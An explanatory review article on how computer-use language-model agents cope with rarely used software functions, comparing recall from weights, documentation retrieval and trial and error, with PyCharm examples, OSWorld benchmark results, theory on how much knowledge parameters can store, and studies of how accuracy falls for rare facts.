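# Recall, Look Up or Try: How Language-Model Agents Handle Rarely Used Software Functions

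## What it takes for an agent to use a rare software function

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions instead of only writing text. A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by receiving pictures of the screen and sending back clicks and keystrokes. Such agents now complete most everyday jobs in common programs. However, large programs contain many functions that few people use, and eventually someone asks an agent to use one of them. The agent can then rely on what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), find instructions and follow them, or try things until something works. Researchers disagree about which of these deserves the effort, and the question is hard to settle partly because a single successful run often involves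 all three.

### One task in PyCharm

*DocOS* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents must find documentation for themselves. Its opening example is a request involving PyCharm, JetBrains' program for writing Python code: "Create a run configuration from a python template." A run configuration is a named set of startup settings, such as which script to run, which version of Python to use, and which folder to run it in. A template is a ready-made form for one type of configuration.

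An agent working from memory must recall the steps from its weights alone: open the Run menu, choose Edit Configurations, press the add button, pick Python, fill in the form, and click OK. If it recalls them correctly, the job takes a handful of actions. Liu and colleagues write that the agent in their example lacks this knowledge, but the example is an illustration, and they did not measure whether the agent knew the steps. The steps have been in public documentation for years, so a large recent model may well reproduce them.

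An agent working from the official guide would open JetBrains' *Run/debug configurations*, the help page for version 2026.1. The steps there match the route above but include some details that an agent relying on memory could easily miss. For instance, the user has to name the configuration, and PyCharm hides some optional settings behind a link called "Modify options".

An agent that clicks around can find a decent clue in the Run menu, but it can easily go wrong in two ways. It might right-click a script and choose Run. PyCharm then runs the script and creates a temporary configuration, whose name appears on the screen much as a permanent one's would. But the agent hasn't chosen a template, and by default PyCharm keeps only five temporary configurations and deletes the older ones. Or the agent might reach the correct dialog and click "Edit configuration templates…", which resembles the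 wording of the request far more than a small add icon does. That link changes the default values for later configurations of the chosen type. It doesn't create a configuration, and no error message appears.

The same loop runs underneath all of this: observe the screen, choose an action, observe again. Liu and colleagues write it down as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting without full sight of the situation. At step $t$ the computer is in some state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a screenshot, and picks an action $a_t$, which moves the computer to state $s_{t+1}$. The choice follows

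$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid o_t, h_{t-1}, I)$$

where $I$ is the user's instruction, $h_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier steps, and $\pi$, the policy, is the model's rule for assigning probabilities to possible actions. With a document $D$ in the input, the choice becomes $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, h_{t-1}, I, D)$.

In this notation, a missing piece of information can come from three sources. Parametric knowledge is what the model can produce from its weights, so it is part of $\pi$. Retrieval adds $D$. Trial and error adds to $h$, since every wrong click leaves a record that later choices can draw on. An agent with the manual still needs its weights to understand it and its history to notice that a dialog failed to open. "With retrieval" and "without retrieval" therefore differ only in whether the agent has $D$, and it uses its weights and history in both cases.

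### Retrieval and grounding

In its basic form, retrieval has four steps. A program splits the documents into sections, often a few hundred words each. An embedding model, usually much smaller than the main model, turns each section into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The program embeds the request too and ranks the sections by similarity, commonly the cosine of the angle between the request's vector $q$ and a section's vector $d$:

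$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Finally it inserts the top few sections into the main model's input. The weights stay as they were.

Retrieval can fail even when the system has found the right help page. The JetBrains page has one section on creating a configuration from a template and another on setting a template's default values. Both concern templates, configurations and the same dialog, so their vectors are probably close together, and similarity in meaning is only a rough guide to which section the agent needs. The page also lists the steps in one section and explains each setting in another, much further down. A system that inserts only the best match would supply the steps without the explanations of the settings.

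On the open web, an agent also needs a search engine and a query. In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn each task into a query naming the application and the operation. They collected up to 50 YouTube videos per query and had the model choose ten by title and description. A model that can process images then checked each video's transcript and ten frames to confirm that the software appeared. They added this filtering because a search can return a person talking to a camera, or a Windows tutorial when the agent is running Linux. A system like this involves several decisions besides the lookup itself, and any of them may contribute to a good result.

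Once the instructions are in the input, the agent still has to carry them out. This requires grounding, which means turning a written step into the right action on the screen. In DocOS a click is a pair of coordinates on a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, so the agent has to turn "select Python" into two numbers. Missing visual details make this harder. In the PyCharm guide, JetBrains shows the add button as a picture, so a plain-text copy of the step reads "click on the toolbar or press Alt+Insert". The copy doesn't identify which button to click, though the agent can still use the keyboard shortcut. Liu, Wang and colleagues chose videos partly because written tutorials often omit visual details of this sort.

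Grounding also includes being in the right place before acting. In DocOS, Liu and colleagues saw some agents attempt an operation without first entering the required mode, and others open the correct panel but stop before changing the setting. Better documentation might not have prevented either failure.

### The two meanings of "long tail"

A long-tailed task is one of many tasks that are each rare but together common. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and each function's use is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the second most popular function gets half as much use as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. The top ten functions then account for 39% of all use. The 900 functions ranked below 100th account for 31%, though none of them reaches 0.14%. Real programs need not follow this curve, but if one did, and requests to agents followed the same pattern, an agent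 that failed on those 900 functions would fail on about three requests in ten. The share could well be higher, because people may hand over the jobs they don't know how to do.

So far "rare" has meant rarely used by people, which affects how often an agent is asked to use a function. With language models, it matters at least as much whether the function is rarely described in the training text, because that affects what the model's weights can store about it.

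Rarely used functions are often also rarely described in public text, but there are exceptions. JetBrains explains on its public run-configuration page how to start a gulp task, a type of automated job from JavaScript projects, before launching a Python script, though presumably few Python programmers ever do this. Conversely, a company's staff may use one screen of its own invoicing program hundreds of times a day while no public text mentions it. Retrieval from the web can help an agent with the gulp task but not with the invoicing program, unless the company supplies its own manual.

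Authors do not always make clear which meaning they intend. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap between agents and people to the scarcity of procedural text in training data, which is a claim about how rarely procedures are described. In DocOS, Liu and colleagues call their tasks long-tailed, but they filtered candidate tasks for agreement with the documentation, clarity and feasibility, without counting how often the tasks were performed or mentioned. They also paired every task with a page of official documentation, so all the tasks belong to the documented part of the tail, however rarely people perform them.

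### Four kinds of missing knowledge

"The agent did not know how" can mean at least four things, and PyCharm has an example of each.

The agent may not know that a function exists. Suppose a user wants teammates to run a program with identical settings. PyCharm's "Store as project file" option saves the configuration as a file in the project, so it can be shared with the code. An agent that doesn't know about this option might write setup instructions for the teammates instead, and it would have little reason to search for something better. Retrieval is harder in this case because the agent doesn't know what to ask for, though a query about the goal ("share run settings with my team") could still find the right section of the documentation.

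The agent may also know that the function exists but not where to find it. This is probably the easiest gap to close, because menus are labeled, opening the wrong one usually wastes only a click or two, and a guide can give the exact location. Settings behind a link such as "Modify options" are harder to find by looking.

The agent also needs to know what an option means. If the "Working directory" box is empty, PyCharm runs the script in the `bin` folder of its own installation. If the user starts the script from its right-click menu, PyCharm uses the folder that contains the script. Whether a script that opens `data.csv` by name alone works can therefore depend on how it is started, and the empty box doesn't show this. An agent that explores the software would find the problem only if it ran the script and read the error. A script that writes a file might put it in the wrong folder without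 producing an error.

Finally, the function may have changed since the model was trained or the instructions were written. JetBrains' *Create and Edit Run/Debug Configurations* covers the same task in version 2019.3. The main route, Run and then Edit Configurations, and the Alt+Insert shortcut are the same in both guides. But the newer version replaces the configuration selector on the Navigation bar with a "Run widget", and the "Templates" entry in the dialog's left-hand list with the link "Edit configuration templates…". A model trained on text from both periods may mix up the two versions, and an old manual can mislead an agent that follows it closely. Trial and error has an advantage here, since the screen always shows the installed version.

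A step-by-step tutorial can fill several of these gaps at once. It shows that the function exists and where to find it, often gives the correct settings, and breaks the job into ordered steps. So when an agent does better with a tutorial, the improvement alone does not show which of these the agent had lacked.

There are three common positions on how agents should handle rarely used functions. The first, which Liu and colleagues defend in DocOS, is that agents should consult documentation, because a fixed set of weights is always incomplete and software keeps changing. The second is that larger or better-trained models will learn these functions, leaving little to look up. The third is that an agent should learn each program by exploring it and save what it finds for later use. Liu and colleagues object in their video study that an agent's own ability limits what it can discover by exploring,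 since an agent that cannot yet perform a complicated procedure is unlikely to find it by chance.

### OSWorld and its scores

Much of the evidence on computer-use agents comes from one benchmark, *OSWorld*, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released with partners in 2024. It has 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications, or 361 without eight Google Drive tasks that depend on network conditions. Each task has a written instruction, a prepared starting state (such as files already open in particular programs) and a script that checks the result. If the task is to fill blank cells in a spreadsheet, the script can fetch the finished file and check those cells. The success rate is the share of tasks whose final state passes.

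In 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, and the best model completed 12.24%. XLANG Lab attributed the models' failures mainly to poor grounding and to not knowing how to operate the software. The group repaired faulty tasks and released the corrected benchmark in July 2025 (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025).

The highest score on the corrected version is now 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results updated on August 7. It belongs to an agent system from Intelligence Indeed that can run code as well as click. The best single model working without code execution is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%. In Steel.dev's separate list of mostly developer-reported scores, with entries up to September 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max ranks first at 86.1%.

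These scores depend partly on how many actions an agent is allowed to take. In Yutori's copy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes 42.9% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Some of that gain may come from recovering after mistakes, which would be trial and error, and some from tasks that need more than 15 steps. The older Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rises from 31.2% to 43.9% and then falls to 41.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the fall may be noise.

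Checking the final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) split more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals so that a grader can follow an agent's progress. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, against 83.4% on OSWorld. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, mostly because the checking script had rejected a valid result. If that rate held for the top OSWorld system, its true score would be about 1.5 points higher. Among the genuine failures, poor planning and failure to verify results were more common than execution and grounding errors, unlike in XLANG Lab's diagnosis of the 2024 models.

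Newer versions of the benchmark are much harder. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 long workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Steel.dev's *osworld 2* lists 32.0% as the best full-completion rate, achieved by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, although it also lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% on a version with modified tasks and grading. The 89.3% that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for that model is from OSWorld 2.1 and includes credit for partly finished tasks, so it is not comparable to the 90.2%.

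A score of 90% on the original tasks is probably weak evidence of how well an agent can use rare functions. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, describes its tasks as simple and realistic, and lists forums and tutorials among their sources. People have already written about any task taken from a forum, quite possibly in text that the models trained on.

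## Theory: how much procedural knowledge weights can hold

A model may fail to recall a rare function because its weights have no room left, or because the function came up too rarely in training for the model to learn it. A larger model would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second. Theorists have studied both, mostly with facts such as birthdays, which are easier to count than procedures. Their results are fairly clear for arbitrary facts but much less clear for software, where someone who knows ten programs can often guess how another works.

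### Capacity in bits per parameter

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up a model's weights, and a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of factual knowledge each parameter can store. They used invented people, because nobody can work out an invented person's birthday from other knowledge. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so learning one takes about 16 bits. A whole biography holds 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

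They trained small models from scratch on up to 10 million of these biographies and recorded the probability that each model gave to each correct value. If a value is one of $V$ equally likely options and the model gives it probability $q$, the model has learned

$$\log_2 V + \log_2 q$$

bits about it. A model that is certain and right gets the full $\log_2 V$, and one that guesses evenly gets zero. Allen-Zhu and Li added this up over all the facts and divided by the number of parameters. When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, or exposures, the peak was about 1 bit.

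The exposure count mattered far more when irrelevant text was mixed in with the facts. With seven parts junk to one part useful text, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures to each fact, but by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures, measured against the same 1-bit baseline. Adding a label, much like a website's name, to the start of each useful passage cut the twentyfold loss to twofold, apparently because the models learned which source contained useful facts.

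In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), each picked at random from 2,048. Every token therefore carried exactly 11 bits and every string 704, with no pattern to learn. A model that has memorized a string can help compress it, so the number of bits saved measures the memorization. As the researchers added strings, the total saved rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

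The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably reflects the different tasks, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentences. Exposure also affected how much models stored from random strings. A model trained on the largest dataset, 8 million strings, stored a little over half as much as it did when trained on smaller ones. The length of training implies that it saw each string about 256 times, and Morris and colleagues expected it to store more with further training.

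*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) proves a storage limit for a much simpler system, a single $d \times d$ table of numbers that has to match each of $p$ inputs to its own output. The limit is $p \ln p = d^2/2$, or about 0.7 bits per parameter. Language models are more complicated than this table, but its capacity also grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For language models, *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) still gives a measured figure of about 2 bits per parameter, and cites a finding that running the same layers several times doesn't raise it.

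### Room for one program's manual

The manual for GIMP, a free image editor, has about 1,870 sections, according to the training study MAGE. The following is a rough estimate, not a published figure, of how many bits a model would need to store it. If a section averages 300 words, the manual has 561,000 words. The low estimate uses about 0.68 bits per word, based on Allen-Zhu and Li's guess that English Wikipedia and English textbooks hold at most 14 billion bits of knowledge in 20.5 billion words. The high estimate assumes that the model must store the exact wording at 12 bits per word, roughly what ordinary compression software needs.

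| What the weights store | 1,000 exposures, no junk (2 bits per parameter) | 100 exposures, no junk (1 bit) | 100 exposures, seven parts junk (0.05 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only: 380,000 bits | 190,000 parameters | 380,000 parameters | 7.7 million parameters |
| Exact wording: 6.7 million bits | 3.4 million parameters | 6.7 million parameters | 135 million parameters |

Even the largest entry is less than 2% of a model with 7 billion parameters, and a model that size is small by current standards. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. One manual would still fit easily if the assumed section length were wrong by a factor of three.

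At the worst rate in the table, storing the exact wording of a thousand manuals of this size would need 135 billion parameters. With the same junk but 1,000 exposures instead of 100, it would need about 9 billion. So for documented software, exposure looks like the tighter limit. A function that few people discuss may appear in the manual, in some copies of it and in a handful of forum threads, which is probably well short of 100 exposures.

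A developer could fix this for a chosen program. Showing a model the GIMP manual 1,000 times would take around 750 million tokens, or 0.005% of the 15 trillion training tokens that Morris and colleagues give for one 8-billion-parameter model. But identical copies might not be enough, because Allen-Zhu and Li found in earlier work that a model can memorize unvaried text word for word and still answer almost no questions about it. They got around this by having a language model write each biography in their training data 40 ways. Training on each version 25 times gave nearly the same capacity as using 1,000 separately worded versions.

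These figures come from invented biographies and models of at most half a billion parameters. Larger models may need fewer exposures. Li cites work in which 7-billion-parameter models picked up facts more effectively than 1-billion-parameter models. The thresholds of 100 and 1,000 exposures therefore suggest that repetition matters a great deal, but they shouldn't be treated as requirements for current models.

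### Items seen once or never

The least exposed functions appear in training text only once or not at all. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, that estimates how much a collection of text leaves out, even though nobody can list the missing items.

Suppose someone collects $N$ forum questions, each about one function of a program. Remove one question at random. The remaining questions will lack its function only if that function came up exactly once. The chance that a question concerns a function absent from the rest is therefore

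$$\frac{n_1}{N}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of functions that came up exactly once. The next question to arrive is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so the same fraction estimates the chance that it concerns something new. If 200 of 1,000 questions are about functions that nobody else asked about, then about 20% of future questions will concern functions missing from the collection. This share is the missing mass. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many functions the program has.

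Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), used the missing mass to derive a lower bound on error. Their argument concerns base models, which have been trained to imitate text and have had no further training. Such models tend to be calibrated: about 30% of the statements they rate as 30% likely are true. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the text from which the training sample was drawn are about people whose birthdays the sample lacks. A model that imitates that text faithfully has to make roughly 20% of its birthday statements about such people. It has no information about their dates, and 364 of the 365 options are wrong, so nearly all of these statements will be false, and its error rate on birthdays will be at least about 20%.

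The argument assumes that the training text contains no errors and consists of independent draws from one source, that plausible false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and that no pattern makes one unseen statement more believable than another. *Innovation* (2026), which re-examines the theorem, points out that one version of the bound guarantees nothing when the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala avoid this with a further assumption about how probable individual facts are.

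Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and to the answer "I don't know". In their model every question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and the training data contain either that answer or an abstention. With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \delta - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

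Here $s$ is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, $N$. The term $\delta$ measures how far the model is from perfect calibration. The term with $w$ allows for lucky guesses, where $w$ is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term allows for random variation in the sample. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is about 18%.

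For software, the same formula can give a much weaker bound. With only 10,000 examples, the sampling term alone is about 0.9, which makes the bound uninformative. The bound also weakens when there are few possible wrong answers. If the unknown is which of eight menus holds a function, there are seven wrong answers, and the guessing term is 2/7, or 29 percentage points, enough to cancel a singleton rate of 20%. Models may still make errors on rare functions in these cases, but the theorem doesn't prove that they must.

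Abstaining affects the error rate more than any of these terms. The 2025 model counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, so a system that always gives it makes no errors. Such a system is badly calibrated because its training text does contain answers, so $\delta$ is large and the bound no longer implies any errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that these errors are inevitable only for base models. After further training, a model can decline to answer what it hasn't learned. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes another way to reduce false statements, by deliberately making a model overconfident in well-learned facts, though this worsens its calibration.

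For an agent, abstaining means stopping, or perhaps searching. Stopping can prevent a harmful click, but it leaves the task undone, and a benchmark such as OSWorld counts an unfinished task as a failure, just like a botched one. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of scoring, so developers who train for such scores have a reason to build agents that guess. The bound concerns false answers, so it can't be read as a limit on success rates. The part that does apply to agents is that a model has no basis for recalling an arbitrary detail that its training text never contained.

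### Memorizing with and without a tool

In theory, an agent that can look things up avoids both limits. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* for a simple kind of question, such as where a named person was born.

Without a tool, their argument is one of counting. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each can be in at most $2^{bP}$ different states. Every possible set of facts requires different answers, and therefore a different state. If there are $n$ people, and attribute $a$ can take $|V_a|$ values, it follows that

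$$P \geq \frac{n}{b}\sum_a \log_2 |V_a|$$

The test data had 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to about 31 bits per person. At 2 usable bits per parameter, storing each person takes about 16 parameters, and doubling the number of people doubles the parameters needed.

A model that can query a database does not need more parameters to answer questions about more people. Houliston and colleagues construct such a model with at most eight layers. It recognizes the attribute in the question, writes the matching query, copies the person's name into it, and copies the returned value into the answer. Its number of parameters still depends on the number of attributes.

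Small models trained from scratch behaved much as the theory predicts. Models without a database needed roughly eight more parameters for each additional fact, while the requirement for models with a database leveled off once there were around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, even models with a database tended to memorize the answers, and they did badly on databases they hadn't seen. Existing models of up to 8 billion parameters learned to query a database in fewer than 20 steps of further training. When they were trained to memorize tens of thousands of facts instead, their scores fell on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, and the smaller models' scores fell most.

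The proof assumes that the database returns the right value for every well-formed query and that the question contains the name to look up. Both are large assumptions for software. The PyCharm user who wants teammates to have the same settings doesn't mention "Store as project file", so the agent has no name to copy. Also, retrieving a birthplace completes the task, but an agent that retrieves the right help page still has to find the button. Houliston and colleagues list computer use among the things their analysis leaves out.

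*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) gives a related result for checking whether $a + b = c$, where $a$ and $b$ are below some number $M$. By the paper's lemma, a learner with a calculator needs to keep no information about its training examples, but to come close to the best possible accuracy without a tool, it must keep an amount that grows at least as fast as $M^3$. For three-digit numbers, $M^3$ is on the order of a billion.

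As a statement about addition, the lemma seems too strong. A learner that already contains a routine for adding would check every sum correctly, and its weights would carry no information about the training examples, with or without a calculator. More generally, Allen-Zhu and Li explain that they used random data because someone could build any fixed set of answers into a model. The $M^3$ figure is therefore plausible only for a learner that treats every sum as a separate fact. Kang and colleagues' own experiment fits this reading. As they increased the number of three-digit numbers in a calculation, a model with 1 billion parameters became much worse at checking it, and running code restored most of the lost accuracy. But a model with 3 billion parameters stayed accurate without code, and it is unlikely to have stored a billion sums.

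### What a model can infer

Kalai and Vempala separate arbitrary facts, which a model must learn by observation, from systematic facts, which follow from rules. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication year of *The Shining*, 1977, as an example of an arbitrary fact, since it doesn't follow from any rule. The missing-mass bound applies only to arbitrary facts.

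Most procedures mix guessable and arbitrary details. A model could guess from other programs that PyCharm keeps its run configurations under the Run menu, but PyCharm's limit of five temporary configurations is arbitrary. The mix affects how much information a procedure holds. Suppose a procedure has five steps, with 20 plausible options at each. If every step is arbitrary, the procedure holds $5 \log_2 20$, or about 22 bits. If conventions let a model pick the right option 90% of the time in four of the steps, those four hold only about 0.15 bits each, and the total falls to about 5 bits.

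The space saved in the weights doesn't bring a matching gain in success. A model that has never seen this procedure gets all four conventional steps right with probability $0.9^4$, or 66%, and the arbitrary one with probability 1 in 20, so it completes the whole procedure about 3% of the time. If all five steps were conventional, it would succeed 59% of the time. A single arbitrary step can therefore make a model fail at a procedure it could otherwise often infer, unless the agent looks that step up or tries the options in turn.

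Houliston and colleagues tested how structure affects storage by making some of their invented facts depend on family name, so that relatives tended to share a birthplace, an address and an occupation. The stronger the dependence, the fewer parameters a model needed to recall the same number of facts. Models can evidently exploit regularities, so a manual full of similar dialogs should take fewer parameters to store than its length suggests.

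Whether one network can learn a rule and its exceptions together is the subject of Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Each training example in their model is a random point $x$ in $d$ dimensions with a label of $+1$ or $-1$:

$$y = \begin{cases} \text{sign}(w_\star \cdot x/\sqrt{d}) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \\ \pm 1 \text{ at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

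The hidden vector $w_\star$ is the rule, and the randomly labeled points are the facts. The training data doesn't mark which examples are which. Farné and colleagues measure how often the learner gets the rule wrong for new points and how often it mislabels facts it saw in training.

A simple linear learner can't do well on both the rule and the facts. Regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights, helps it find the rule up to a point but makes it worse at recalling facts. Learners with far more parameters than the rule requires can do better, because they can use some of the extra ones to memorize exceptions to the rule. When facts made up 10% of the data, one such learner recalled them almost perfectly and still came close to the lowest possible error on the rule for that amount of data, 20.1%. But spare parameters weren't sufficient by themselves, since another learner of unlimited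 size, with a different mathematical form, couldn't keep both errors low. In an experiment with photographs, deeper networks that learned their own features largely avoided the trade-off.

Applied loosely to software, the model suggests that a large network can learn general conventions and also remember where a program departs from them, but only if it saw those departures in training. For an unseen fact, the rule does no better than chance. A network relying on convention would also have no warning that its guess might be wrong, because the guess comes from the same rule that works elsewhere. Farné and colleagues' model has a single rule, two possible labels and no sequences of steps, and they don't claim that it describes realistic tasks.

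Li divides a model's parameters along similar lines but uses "procedural" in an unusual sense, to mean general skills such as reasoning, following instructions and using tools. Better training can fit these skills into fewer parameters. Facts such as founding dates don't compress in this way, and among open-weight models of a given size, newer ones recalled no more of them than older ones. Knowing the steps for an obscure filter is procedural knowledge in the usual sense, but part of it, such as an odd menu location, behaves like Li's facts. Newer models should therefore get better at finding their way around unfamiliar software without growing, while their recall of odd menu locations should depend more on size and exposure. No theorem gives the proportions, since nobody has measured how much of a typical procedure is arbitrary.

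### Private and changed software

All of these calculations concern software that the training text describes. If a company's invoicing program appears in no public text, a model of any size can know what the program has in common with others, but none of its peculiarities. The missing-mass estimate doesn't help here, because a count of singletons in public text predicts only what more public text would contain.

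Software that changes after training causes a different problem. Suppose a million web pages describe a menu entry and the developer then moves it. This function is among the safest by the singleton count, but the model will now recall the old location, probably with confidence. Kalai and colleagues treat such mismatches between training and use as a separate cause of error, which their theorem about arbitrary facts doesn't cover. Houliston and colleagues' result doesn't cover them either, because it assumes a complete and correct database. In practice, a company may have no manual for its own program, and a public manual may describe last year's version.

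How well a model copes in these cases depends on how closely the private program follows familiar conventions, or on how much of the old procedure still works after the update. Both vary between programs, and only testing an agent on the software itself can show how well it will do.

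## Frequency studies: how accuracy falls as functions get rarer

If the theory is right, a model should recall an arbitrary detail less reliably the less often it appeared in the training text. Testing this on a real model requires counting the mentions, which is slow when the text runs to hundreds of gigabytes and impossible for outsiders when the developer keeps it private. The two founding studies used trivia questions. Later work applied the idea to functions in programming libraries, which are easier to count than menu commands.

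### Counting the documents behind a question

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents relevant to each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document is relevant if it mentions both Dante and Florence, the main names in the question and the answer. They found these documents with an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database. The linker took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of training text.

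A document counted for mentioning both Dante and Florence may not give his birthplace, so the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions. A third contained the answer, another 27% contained something useful, and 40% were irrelevant. Even with these rough counts, accuracy clearly rose with the number of documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 counted documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

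Two checks suggest that questions about rare things are not inherently harder. People given the background text did best on the rare questions. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had few. This is strong evidence that training on relevant documents makes models more accurate, though few researchers can afford to repeat the experiment.

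Accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose slowly with model size, in a straight line against its logarithm. Extending that line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need over $10^{18}$ parameters to match people, about 600,000 times the size of the largest open-weight model in Li's study. An extrapolation this long is unreliable, and the introduction to Kandpal's paper gives a figure a thousand times smaller.

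Supplying the right Wikipedia paragraph worked far better. Accuracy was then somewhat higher on rare questions than on common ones, as it was for people. Paragraphs found by BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to unusual words, also helped most on rare questions, although the search was slightly less reliable for them.

### Popularity thresholds

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured a subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article, which avoided the counting. Its test set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions covering 16 relationships, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost all the relationships. One exception was the country a subject belongs to, which models could often guess from the subject's name.

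Larger models were only slightly more accurate on the least popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, found steady gains with size. Mallen and colleagues suspect that the older question sets contain mostly popular subjects, in which case the questions that Kandpal and colleagues counted as rare weren't very rare.

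Adding the top search result to GPT-3's input corrected its answer on 17% of questions and spoiled a correct answer on 10%. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the corrected cases but only 14% of the spoiled ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore used retrieval only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold. They set a threshold for each relationship, choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of questions. The best system with thresholds scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best system without them.

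The right threshold depends on the model. With keyword search, GPT-3 needed retrieval for only 40% of questions, while the smallest models needed it for nearly all of them. A rule tuned on one model would waste searches on a better one. Page views are also an imperfect guide, because they measure how many people read about a subject, not how much is written about it. Usage counts for software functions would have the same weakness. Later systems use models trained to decide when to search.

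### Stored but not recalled

A model that gets a rare fact wrong may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to produce it. In 2022 most researchers assumed that the fact had never been stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested the two possibilities separately with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

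To test storage, they gave a model the text of an article up to the point where the fact appears. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers on either task were right. They counted a fact as known only if the model passed four questions asked without the article, two in each direction. An example in one direction is "Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?" and in the other, "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

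The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when answering immediately, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. Rarity reduced recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

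For small models, storage was still the main problem. Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. So the older view fit the models of its time, but it no longer describes what the best models know about Wikipedia's contents, and those models have fewer than $10^{18}$ parameters.

A model might fail to recall a stored fact for several reasons. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how rare facts produce few and noisy weight updates during training, so more common associations can override them. Standard methods of choosing output words also discard unlikely options, which may include the right one. Calderon and colleagues think that recall stays tied to the form in which the fact appeared in training. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the original text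 and 74% when it was reversed. But reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose from a list of answers.

This may matter for software. A manual usually starts from a function and explains what it does, while a user starts from a goal and needs to find the function, which is more like a reverse question. A menu works like a list of possible answers, so an agent might recognize a command on the screen that it could not have named beforehand. This is only a guess, since Calderon and colleagues tested single facts, not procedures.

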